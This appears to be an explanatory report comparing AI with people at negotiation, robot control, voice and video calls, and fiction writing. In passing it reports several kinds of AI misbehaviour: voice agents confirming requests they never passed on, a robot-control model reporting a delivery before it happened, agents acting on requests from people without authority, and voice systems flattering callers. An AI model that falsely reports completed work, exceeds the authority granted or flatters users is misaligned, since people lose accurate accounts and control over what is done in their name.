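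The experiments also leave out most of the work around the bargaining. They usually tell each side exactly what every term is worth, whereas a company's buyer has to find out what the company needs, what rival suppliers charge and how badly the supplier wants the order. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, suggests that gathering such information is now harder than the bargaining itself. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

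*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, covers more of the process. Customers' agents search for businesses, question them, sometimes negotiate, and then pay. Researchers can also measure how easily other agents manipulate the customers' agents. The customers and businesses are synthetic, so this test doesn't provide a human baseline either.

Authority is another gap. A human buyer may need approval for a large order and has to know when to ask for it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests nine models in 2,160 supply-chain negotiations but leaves out approval layers, cost databases and human sign-off. It compares the models with the theoretically best strategy, not with people. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that companies are still deciding how much authority to give agents that already negotiate and close deals.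 In an experiment, Anthropic let its agents commit employees to deals without asking them, but it advises against doing so elsewhere. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since consulted law firms about how an agent should pursue its client's interests while respecting the other side.

Nobody has compared AI with people over a long business relationship. Nearly all the experiments consist of single negotiations, so a bluff or a grudge can't affect later deals. A buyer who deals with the same supplier for years may pay more now to get priority in a later shortage. Vaccaro and Curhan list the effects of repeated dealings as an open question, including whether friendliness helps more as trust builds and whether early gains from toughness disappear as the other side grows resentful.

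## How far has AI come in controlling robots?

AI can write software for an off-the-shelf robot many times faster than people who are not robotics experts. It is less dependable at deciding what a robot should do next and at moving the robot's arms and hands, especially in places or on tasks it has not trained for. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate for robots sorting parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, but those robots were doing one narrow job.

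### Why robot control counts as a computer task

A person at a computer can control a robot by writing its software, telling it which step to take next, or steering it directly while watching through its cameras. People can do all of this remotely, so it is computer work even though the result is physical.

The right human baseline for robot control is a person operating the same robot remotely. Someone who folds a shirt by hand has a sense of touch and ten flexible fingers, which the robot may lack. If a skilled operator can't get the robot to fold the shirt either, the AI's failure doesn't show that it is worse than a person at any computer task.

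Most published comparisons measure AI-controlled robots against people working by hand. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. That figure is useful to an employer deciding whether to replace warehouse staff. But people are also slow when they steer a robot remotely, so AI is probably less far behind a remote operator.

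### Writing the robot's software

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. None was a robotics expert. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude could not do the work alone at the time because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

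Less than a year later, Claude could do most of the work alone. In a second *Project Fetch* report, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved each step. Opus 4.7 needed less than 10 minutes for the four tasks that both teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. Anthropic had not made a concerted effort to improve its models at robotics.

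Opus 4.7 was much faster than beginners but failed at the last and hardest step, writing a program that makes the robot fetch the ball by itself. Its program moved the robot behind the ball but pushed the ball too clumsily to bring it back. The volunteers who got that far also failed, although people steering the robot by hand could nudge the ball back after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked. Opus 4.7 had not practised on this robot, but the open warehouse used for the project was easy to move around in.

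Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a harder test, in which AI had to program a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on real-world jobs, divided the work into five programs:

- make a map of the office from video;
- work out where the drone is on the map;
- fly from room to room;
- recognise the person from a photo;
- follow the person at a steady distance.

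Andon's staff wrote the baseline programs with help from coding agents. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 15 models, matched the baseline on four of the five tasks in at least one of ten simulated runs, but on average it matched only three. The models' average results lagged their best results by about six months.

The models were weakest at making the map, and errors in the map carried over into the programs that used it. On the real drone, Fable 5's program followed a person more closely than Andon's did, but it also flew the drone into a wall it had identified as a doorway. The test used slow flight in a single office, which the models had video of, so the results may not carry over to crowds or the outdoors. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the mapping problem may already be smaller.

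### Choosing the next step

Andon Labs has also tested how well AI can direct a robot that already has working software. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a small wheeled robot with no arms, so that success would not depend on delicate movements. The AI had to deliver butter to someone in the building by choosing from simple actions such as driving forward, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on a map and sending a message.

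Three people did the same tasks through a web page, with the same tools as the AI. Nobody told them the tasks or the layout in advance. The best model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the door | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains the butter | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
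| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Cross the building in several short trips | 40% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |
| **Average** | **40%** | **95%** |

The gap between Gemini and people is too large to be due to chance, even though the samples are small. Each model tried each task five times, so Gemini succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts. If each person tried each task once, people succeeded in 17 of 18.

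Some failures had little to do with robots. No model detected that the recipient had moved. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived but returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Extra training for robot work did not help, since a version of Gemini designed for it averaged only 27%.

All of these models are now old, and current models would probably score well above 40%. Google DeepMind's newer planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026).

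Google tested this planner with an AI moving a real robot, an AI moving a simulated one, and a person moving the robot remotely. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planner beat the previous version in all three tests. Using a human operator is a good way to isolate planning, because clumsy AI control of the arms can't cause a failure. However, Google compared the new planner only with the old one and not with a human planner, so the test can't show whether AI has caught up with people since Butter-Bench.

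### Steering the motors

Moving an arm or a hand takes much finer control than driving a butter tray. Many leading robotics companies use a vision-language-action model, which takes in pictures and words and produces movements. It typically works like this:

1. Cameras photograph the scene, and sensors measure the position of each of the robot's joints.
2. The model receives the images, the joint positions and an instruction, such as "put the watering can in the green bin".
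3. It predicts a short sequence of movements, perhaps one second long. Each movement is a set of targets for the joints and the gripper.
4. Simpler software converts the targets into commands for the motors, and the robot moves.
5. The model receives new images and predicts the next sequence, so it can adjust if the can has slipped.

Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from many images and much text, so it may recognise a watering can before it has picked one up. They then train it to control a robot's movements. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2 on videos, simulations and examples of people operating robots remotely. The AI therefore learns partly from human operators, the kind of people it has to match.

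Speed is a serious problem. Suppose a robot needs new joint targets 50 times a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. A large model that reasons for two seconds would miss 100 of them. Predicting 50 movements at once gives the model a second before it has to produce more, but the later movements depend on an old picture. If the next prediction takes 200 milliseconds, the robot makes another 10 movements before it can react to anything new. In 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence developed a method to keep large models fast and precise despite such delays.

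Many designs therefore pair a slow planner with a fast controller. In the system Google DeepMind (2025) described, a reasoning model plans each step in words and a vision-language-action model carries it out. The controller can keep the arm steady while the planner takes seconds to work out that the can belongs in the green bin. Planners still can't be too slow. Sharrock and colleagues found that robotics companies were using much smaller language models than the best available, partly to reduce delay.

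Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so commands have to cross a network, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Google DeepMind also makes a smaller model that runs on the robot itself.

### From the laboratory to the factory

By February 2026, robots could reliably do some simple handling jobs in places designed for them, but little beyond that. Rivière and Denain sorted tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially:

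| Task | Stage | Best evidence | New settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up varied items in a warehouse | In commercial use | Over 99% reliable | Many kinds of object, but in a fixed workspace |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the laboratory | About 95% over one hour, roughly four times slower than a worker | Not shown |
| Insert small objects, such as a key in a lock | Serious limits even in the laboratory | About five times slower than a person with a key | Not shown |
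| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person does the screwing | Not shown |

Laundry folding and tidying were exceptions, because Physical Intelligence's models could do both in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar objects.

Results have improved since then, but they vary greatly by task. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates for the model released in July. With a five-fingered hand, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and used a dustpan in 32%. With simple two-fingered grippers, its success rates ranged from 74% to 90% for picking up objects, sorting tools and inserting parts.

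Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than its predecessor's, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. If the increases in success rate are relative, a robot that used to complete a task 40% of the time would now complete it 52% to 80% of the time.

Humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany took metal brackets from bulk containers and put them into trays in the order the cars needed them. The planner kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the models improved over a few weeks of extra training and performed just as well on the real lines. A working factory is a harder test than a laboratory, but this was still a fixed job in a controlled place.

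The 96% figure is hard to judge. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. There is also no score for remote operators doing the same work. If 96% is the success rate for each bracket and a tray holds ten, about 66% of trays would be free of errors before any corrections.

Factories often need better than 96%. Ken Macken, chief executive of Workr Robotics, told Assembly Magazine that manufacturers use robots for jobs that must go right every time. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult. DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks. A robot that scores 96% on brackets may therefore do much worse at another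 job.

Xiaomi has reported an even higher success rate, 98% on an assembly task in a car factory, one percentage point below the human level. All About Industries' *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* says it is unclear how many cycles the company counted, what it treated as an error and whether people stepped in. Xiaomi's earlier figure of 90.2% came from only about 142 cycles, based on a three-hour run at 76 seconds a cycle.

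### Working with an unfamiliar robot

Physical Intelligence provides the most direct comparison between AI and remote human operators on arm movements. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's π0.7 model folded T-shirts with a two-armed industrial robot 80% of the time. The training data included folding by other robots but not by this one. Experienced remote operators did about as well when they first tried the task on the same robot, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

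This is good evidence that AI can match people at steering a robot that is new to both, at least for one task. It doesn't show that AI can match an operator who has practised for a week, and an employer would normally let a new operator practise. The company also ran the test itself.

Robot-control models are becoming easier to adapt to new equipment. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's smaller model can usually learn to control a new two-armed robot in a few hours, from fewer than 200 examples. But companies still expect to need examples from each customer. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers upload data from their own robots, train a model on it and run the model from the cloud. This is far less work than programming each movement, but the AI can't yet start a new job from written instructions alone, as a contractor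 can.

The business is also at an early stage. Physical Intelligence had no revenue in October, when it was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). The company says that practical uses of robots "are not easy".

### Is the AI or the hardware to blame?

The simplest way to tell whether the hardware or the AI is causing a failure is to have a skilled person control the same robot. If the person succeeds where the AI fails, the hardware is good enough and the AI is the problem. This happened in Butter-Bench. It also happened with the beach ball, which people could bring back by steering the robot by hand, while Claude's program could not control the robot well enough to do so.

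When the person and the AI do equally well, the cause of the remaining failures is less clear. The robot that folded T-shirts may have been badly suited to the 20% of attempts that failed, or both the model and the operators may have needed practice. If a week of practice raised the operators' success rate to 99%, the robot's arms could not have been the main obstacle.

The low scores with five-fingered hands may also reflect limits in the AI, the hand or both. The hand has 22 movements to coordinate, which makes it harder for AI to control, but it may also lack the touch or precision that the work requires. The two-fingered grippers scored higher, but they did different tasks, so their scores don't show which is responsible. To find out, Google DeepMind would need to have people operate the same hand on the same tasks.

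Cost can keep robots out of a job even when they can do it. Anthropic built an index of physical tasks in American jobs and found that robots could already do three-quarters of them, mostly in limited settings, but were cost-competitive for only 0.3%. Better AI would help by making robots faster and reducing the need for supervision, but it would not by itself make motors cheaper or batteries last longer.

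### How soon could robots do general physical work?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree mainly about these physical limits. They debate when AI will reach Cotra's milestone of a self-sustaining AI population, which would require robots to do everything from mining to repairing power plants. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

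Cotra believes that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI could make them much more useful. Cotra also expects robots' physical skills to improve together. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time because they trained on a very broad range of material, and robots might learn many jobs in the same way. Demand for AI chips gives companies a strong reason to automate chip factories.

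Lee thinks robot bodies are far from good enough. A human hand can sense how hard it is gripping and adjust before it crushes something, and a human body can work for decades. A robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Even after someone builds a humanoid with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. Starship's delivery robots worked well on pavements six years before the conversation, but they still aren't everywhere.

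Lee and Cotra also disagree about the last few tasks to be automated. Lee expects companies to use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because this will be cheaper than a humanoid that can do everything. Those people would be needed at mines, building sites and telephone poles all over the world. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory also exists only in the heads of experienced workers. Cotra replies that companies can train AI on the most valuable of these tasks, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn others from textbooks and by trial and error.

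The disagreement is much smaller if the question is only whether AI can control the robots. Lee had said before the conversation that AI might have the necessary mental abilities within 10 years, but too few bodies to use them. Lee also thinks an AI could run a society by instructing people with cameras and earpieces, and that this could happen a decade or more before robots could replace those people. AI could therefore match remote operators while most physical work still needed humans on site.

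Cotra's forecast also includes a route that doesn't depend on humanoid robots, in which a superintelligent AI invents tiny or semi-biological machines that can reproduce. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

To judge progress on the robot route, Cotra would watch for better robot hands, faster robot production and a fall in the number of people needed to keep AI running. Cotra guesses that number is now in the tens of millions. Lee would take a rapid increase in cheap, reliable humanoid robots as a sign of having been too pessimistic. That would be true even if the robots' hands were still poor, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

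## How far has AI come in live voice and video calls?

AI can conduct some structured phone calls at least as well as people. In a field experiment with about 70,000 job applicants, those who spoke to an AI interviewer received more job offers than those who spoke to a human recruiter. AI is not as good at passing for a person. When listeners tried to distinguish nine voice systems from 2025 from real people, they judged even the best system to be human less than a third of the time. There is very little evidence about ordinary video meetings, in which several people share a screen and know each other.

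Someone on a video call has to hear, see, decide when to speak, speak, show a face and contribute something useful. A phone call requires all of these except seeing and showing a face. A system can be good at some of these skills and poor at others, and the AI that callers most enjoy talking to may often fail to do what they asked.

### From a chain of models to a single one

The older design is a chain of three models. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Developers can put almost any language model in the middle. However, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the transcript leaves out tone and pacing, and that each model has to wait for the one before it.

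A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound directly, so it can detect annoyance in a caller's voice. Early versions still took strict turns, and the main model could start work only after a small program called a turn detector determined that the caller had finished. If the detector responded too soon, it cut the caller off, and if it responded too late, the reply felt slow. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), a short pause or some background noise could cause it to make a mistake.

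Some newer speech-to-speech models are "full-duplex", meaning they listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, they choose whether to talk, keep listening, interrupt or use a tool. They can say "mhmm" without taking over the conversation, and they can detect an objection while still talking. OpenAI switched ChatGPT's voice mode to this design in July 2026 with a model called GPT-Live.

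A model that has to react this quickly has little time to work through hard questions, so GPT-Live passes them to a larger model and keeps the conversation going until the answer arrives. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that GPT-Live scored 84.2% on GPQA, a test of expert-level science, compared with 45.3% for the previous voice mode. On BrowseComp, which tests difficult web searches, the score rose from 0.7% to 75.2%.

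Passing work to another model also creates a new way to fail. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* reports that some developers found GPT-Live-1 would confirm a request aloud without having passed it on. OpenAI says version 1.1, released to developers in November, completes tasks more consistently, but it has not published test results.

### How long a reply takes

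People in conversation typically leave about a fifth of a second between turns. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used gaps of 180 to 230 milliseconds when joining synthetic sentences into lifelike dialogues. A gap that short leaves no time to think of a reply from scratch, so people must start planning one while the other person is still talking, which a system that waits for silence can't do.

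The table shows where the time goes in each design. The figures are invented but plausible, in milliseconds.

| Step | Chain | Single model, taking turns | Single model, full-duplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for enough silence | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Finish the transcript | 100 | – | – |
| Produce the first words or sounds | 350 | 300 | 200 |
| Start speech synthesis | 150 | – | – |
| Send sound over the network | 100 | 100 | 100 |
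| **Total** | **1,200** | **900** | **300** |

In this example, replacing the chain with a single model saves 300 milliseconds, while removing the wait for silence saves at least 500. Developers can shorten the wait, but the AI will then interrupt more people who have only paused to think.

Real systems still respond more slowly than people. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed times to first sound of 0.57 seconds for Eleven Realtime v1 Max, 0.81 for Grok Voice 3.0 and 1.34 for GPT-Live-1 working with GPT-6 Astra. These are roughly three to seven times the usual gap between turns in human conversation. GPT-Live-1's result shows that a full-duplex model can still be slow to answer.

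Faster voice models can also be less accurate. Raon SpeechChat starts to reply in 0.04 seconds, faster than a person, but gets 57.5% of spoken reasoning questions right. StepAudio 3 Realtime gets 99.7% right but takes almost nine seconds to start. People also pause before answering hard questions, so a one-second delay may sound natural after "Can we afford this?" but odd after "Can you hear me?"

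Knowing when to stay quiet is a separate skill. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated call in which the customer told someone else in the room to give them a moment. The AI stopped in the middle of its question and told the customer to take their time. OpenAI's model at the time responded to every real interruption, but it ignored only 6% of the sounds it should have ignored, such as coughs and side remarks.

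Newer models handle interruptions and pauses much better, but it is hard to know which is best. GPT-Live-1 and the older GPT-Realtime-2.1 both score about 95% on the part of the Full-Duplex-Bench test that Artificial Analysis uses. On OpenAI's version of the test, GPT-Live-1 is 30 percentage points ahead, according to *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The part that Artificial Analysis uses is probably too easy to separate the leading systems.

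### Giving the voice a face

Developers add an avatar model to show a face speaking the reply. The model typically takes a photo or video of a person and the audio of the reply. For each short stretch of audio, it predicts how the mouth, eyes and head should move, then generates video frames to match.

Animating a talking face is harder live than in a recording. A model making a recorded video can use the whole sentence before it draws anything, and can take minutes to do so. A live avatar running at 25 frames per second has 40 milliseconds for each frame. It also has to shape the lips for upcoming sounds. If the system holds back 200 milliseconds of speech to do this, it adds a delay as long as the typical gap between speakers in human conversation. The avatar also needs to look as if it is listening while the other person talks, when it has no speech of its own to guide its face.

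Recorded avatars are realistic but still distinguishable from people. *Avatar V* (2026) describes a test in which judges saw a real video and an AI-generated one of the same person and had to pick the real one. They were right 77.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 61.1% of cases, at least one of three judges picked the wrong video. A high figure is expected with three judges, because if each were independently wrong 22.2% of the time, at least one would err in about 53% of cases. If all three were guessing, at least one would err in 87.5% of cases. The test used recorded video, so it doesn't show how the avatar would do in a live call, where a suspicious person could ask it to turn its head or hold up an object.

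### Can AI pass for a person?

Jones and Bergen reported in 2025 that language models could pass a written Turing test, in which people try to tell whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. Speech is harder because the voice can reveal that the speaker is a machine even if the words seem human.

Li and colleagues ran what they describe as the first Turing test of speech-to-speech systems. They recorded 28 people talking to nine systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. They often told the AI to play a human role, such as the speaker's mother or a friend back from a holiday. 397 people listened to these recordings, mixed with conversations between two humans, and judged whether the second speaker in each was human.

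Listeners took the AI systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. Li and colleagues treat anything above 50% as a pass, but listeners would still take a system at 51% for human much less often than they do a real person.

The systems understood the conversation at close to human level, but they spoke with a mechanical rhythm, little emotion, and none of the "ums" and breaths of natural speech. They also agreed, apologised and praised too much. One called a plan to spend five days in Korea a fantastic choice. Dialogues that the researchers scripted and played in synthetic voices fooled listeners more often than most of the live systems did, so the sound of the voice was only part of the problem.

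The test was easier for the AI than a real call in some ways. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses, which hid the AI's delays, and removed conversations in which it identified itself as an AI. The listeners also couldn't ask questions. However, the systems tested are now more than a year old, and GPT-Live's murmurs and quicker reactions address some of the faults that let listeners identify them. Newer systems would probably do better, but it isn't known by how much.

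Passing as human could also get harder as listeners become more familiar with AI. The people most familiar with it judged 78.8% of the recordings correctly, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Li and colleagues also trained an AI judge that was right 96% of the time, compared with 73% for people. Software running on a call might therefore detect an AI voice that fools the listener.

### Why deepfake fraud is weak evidence

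Criminals have used fake voices and faces on calls to get people to send money. Usually, a person runs the call and AI only disguises them. The fraudster speaks into software that changes their voice and face, or plays a clip prepared in advance, and decides what to say, when to say it and how to answer doubts. Most of these cases therefore don't show that AI can take part in a video call by itself.

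Such fraud is also weak evidence of how good the disguise is. Victims may be expecting a call from their boss, be under pressure to act quickly, and blame anything strange on a bad connection. Failed attempts rarely make the news, so a few successes don't show how often people are fooled. A case in which AI chose every sentence and dealt with the victim's questions would be much stronger evidence that it can handle a live call.

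*React to This (RTT)* (2025) proposes a test in which a judge interacts for one minute with an embodied agent, such as a robot, and decides whether it is acting by itself or a person is operating it. The same question would work for avatars on video calls, but the paper reports no results for them.

### Job interviews by AI

An AI can be useful on a call without passing for a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a recruitment company hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI called Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna chained together speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis, and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters but could adapt its follow-up questions. Human recruiters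 then reviewed every interview, along with the applicant's test scores, and decided whom to hire.

| Result | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered enough of the required topics and opened and closed naturally | 39% | 42% |
| Applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Offers rose by about one for every hundred applicants, a relative increase of 12%. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of interview, although they found the AI less natural. When given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI.

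Recruiters gave higher scores and more job offers to applicants whom the AI had interviewed. This was probably not because they were too generous to people they had not interviewed themselves, since unsuitable hires should have been more likely to drop out, and the new staff were not. Applicants in the AI group were 17% more likely to get a job and stay in it for at least a month. In their 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive. They attribute the AI's success largely to consistency, since it asked relevant questions more reliably than a large group of recruiters did.

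This is strong evidence that AI can match people at one kind of call, though a favourable one, with a set list of topics, one other speaker and no decision to make at the end. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, points out that the experiment covers a single provider, labour market and type of job. Even in this setting, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the system had technical trouble in 7% of cases. Other calls may suit AI less well. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which AI was less effective than people at collecting debts by phone.

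### Customer service by phone

Customer service is harder than an interview because the AI has to correctly change something, such as a flight or an order. τ-Voice tests this with 278 tasks from retail, airlines and telecoms. A simulated customer calls, and a program checks whether the AI left the company's database in the correct state.

In March 2026, voice systems completed 31% to 51% of the tasks when the sound was clear, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in writing. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the spoken conversation, where a system might have to catch a spelled-out name over traffic noise and then use it to find the account.

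*𝜏-voice*, a paper from Sierra, the company behind the test, reports that the best voice score rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for one released in April 2026. Most of that gain came from a single xAI model that could reason during the call. Artificial Analysis now uses a newer version of the test, on which the best score in November was 82.8%.

Artificial Analysis also tests the models with real callers. Paid participants call two unnamed systems, give both the same task, such as handling a takeaway order, and say which they preferred (*Announcing the Speech Agent Arena*, 2026). The table compares the two tests.

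| System | τ-Voice 2.0, simulated callers | Speech Agent Arena, human callers |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 | 82.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 47.6% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 93.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Live completes more than 90% of the arena's tasks but less than a third of τ-Voice's. The arena has only 15 tasks that require an action, and they seem much simpler than τ-Voice's. A company that takes restaurant bookings could reasonably rely on the arena's figures, but one that handles billing disputes should pay more attention to τ-Voice.

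Callers' preferences don't reliably show whether the AI did the job. In August, the system callers liked best, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed only 74.6% of its tasks. Some calls sounded successful even though the action had failed, which could be worse for a customer than an outright refusal.

On simple calls, how well developers build a system seems to matter more than which of the two designs they choose. In the *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, a chain from ElevenLabs completed 90.5% of tasks, about the same as GPT-Realtime-2.1's 91.5%, despite using an older and cheaper language model. Two other chains completed only 73.7% and 69.9%.

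Neither test has a human baseline. τ-Voice compares speech with writing, and the arena compares AI systems with each other. Call-centre staff also mishear names and forget to process refunds, so 83% could be close to their performance or worse. τ-Voice's callers are also synthetic and speak only English. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real people who hesitate and correct themselves, but it too compares AI systems with each other.

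### Meetings with several people

Most work calls are not customer service calls. The product manager in the earlier example spent eight hours a week running team meetings. An AI running those meetings would have to keep track of what each person wants and who is allowed to decide.

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 voice systems on simulated conversations with two to seven people. In one, a family is driving to the airport. A parent has to arrive by 10:00, and a child interrupts to ask for a stop at the park. The AI has to check whether there is time and get the parent's approval. It passes only if it handles everyone's requests correctly and keeps private information private.

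Grok Voice 3.0 did best on conversations that needed only talk, passing 62% of them. GPT-Realtime-2 did best on those that also required actions, passing 65%. Systems that could take actions succeeded 20% to 29% less often, in relative terms, with four to seven people than with two or three. In some of the passes, the AI took actions that the speaker had no authority to request, or acted in the wrong person's name. Excluding those passes lowered the best score on conversations with actions from 65% to 52.5%.

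Better hearing would solve only part of the problem. For one of the weaker models, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the researchers removed overlapping speech, labelled who was speaking to whom, and summarised what each person wanted. Its success rate rose from 19% to only 31%, because it still could not reconcile the requests. Stronger models may be better at reconciling them, but the researchers did not test stronger models this way, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their failure is due to hearing.

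Even μ-Bench is very different from a normal meeting. Its participants are simulated and have no shared history, and there is nothing to see. Vision is the least tested part of a call. GPT-Live launched without video or screen sharing, and none of the task tests above include either. In a design review, for example, an AI would have to notice which button a colleague was pointing at and connect it to what they were saying.

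A human contractor on the first day also doesn't know that two colleagues argued about the same feature last month, or that "fine" from one of them means no. It would be unfair to fail an AI for missing this in its first meeting. A better test would give an AI and several human newcomers the same notes and documents, have each join a different team's weekly meetings for two months, and then ask each team whether it would keep its new member. The results from the final weeks would matter most, because by then the human newcomers would have learned how their teams work.

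## How far has AI come in creating content?

AI can write a page of fiction that many readers prefer to a trained writer's, and make songs and short videos that people often mistake for human work. It is less reliable at the jobs that clients pay for, such as making an advertisement that shows the right product in every shot. There is also far more AI music than people choose to listen to.

Creative work by AI can be judged by whether people can tell that AI made it, whether they prefer it to human work, and whether they seek it out or pay for it when they could have something else. Blind tests use one of the first two standards. AI can meet one standard and fail the others. For example, a listener may be unable to tell an AI song from a human one and still never play it again, and a reader may enjoy a story they recognise at once as AI-made.

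### Writing

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared fiction by three AI models with fiction by 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and models produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then read unlabelled pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and chose the better written one. The writers never judged their own work.

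At first, the AI models received only the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. The researchers then fine-tuned one model, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures in the middle column are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
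|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% |

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found that general readers mostly praised flow and clarity, while trained writers looked at voice, character and imagery. General readers also hardly agreed with each other about which passages were better.

These models are now old, and newer ones might need less extra training to write prose that the experts prefer. But the instructions described in detail what happens in each passage, so the study tested prose more than invention. It also asked the human writers to imitate someone else, which may not be what they do best.

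A much larger test is less informative. More than 86,000 people took a New York Times quiz comparing AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. But AI had picked the competing human passages, and the blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, thought some of them were not especially good.

People who fail to identify AI writing may still notice that it differs from human writing. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* discusses a 2024 experiment in which people correctly judged whether a poem was by AI or a human only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This suggests that they could hear some difference but tended to mistake the AI poems for human ones.

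Readers are somewhat better at recognizing AI writing in news. The Columbia Journalism Review asked its readers to tell the opening lines of real news stories from ChatGPT's, and nearly 1,500 responses averaged about 60% correct. In a company's test, *Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time*, accuracy rose from 55% to 75% as reading time increased. Neither test covers a journalist's main work, finding things out.

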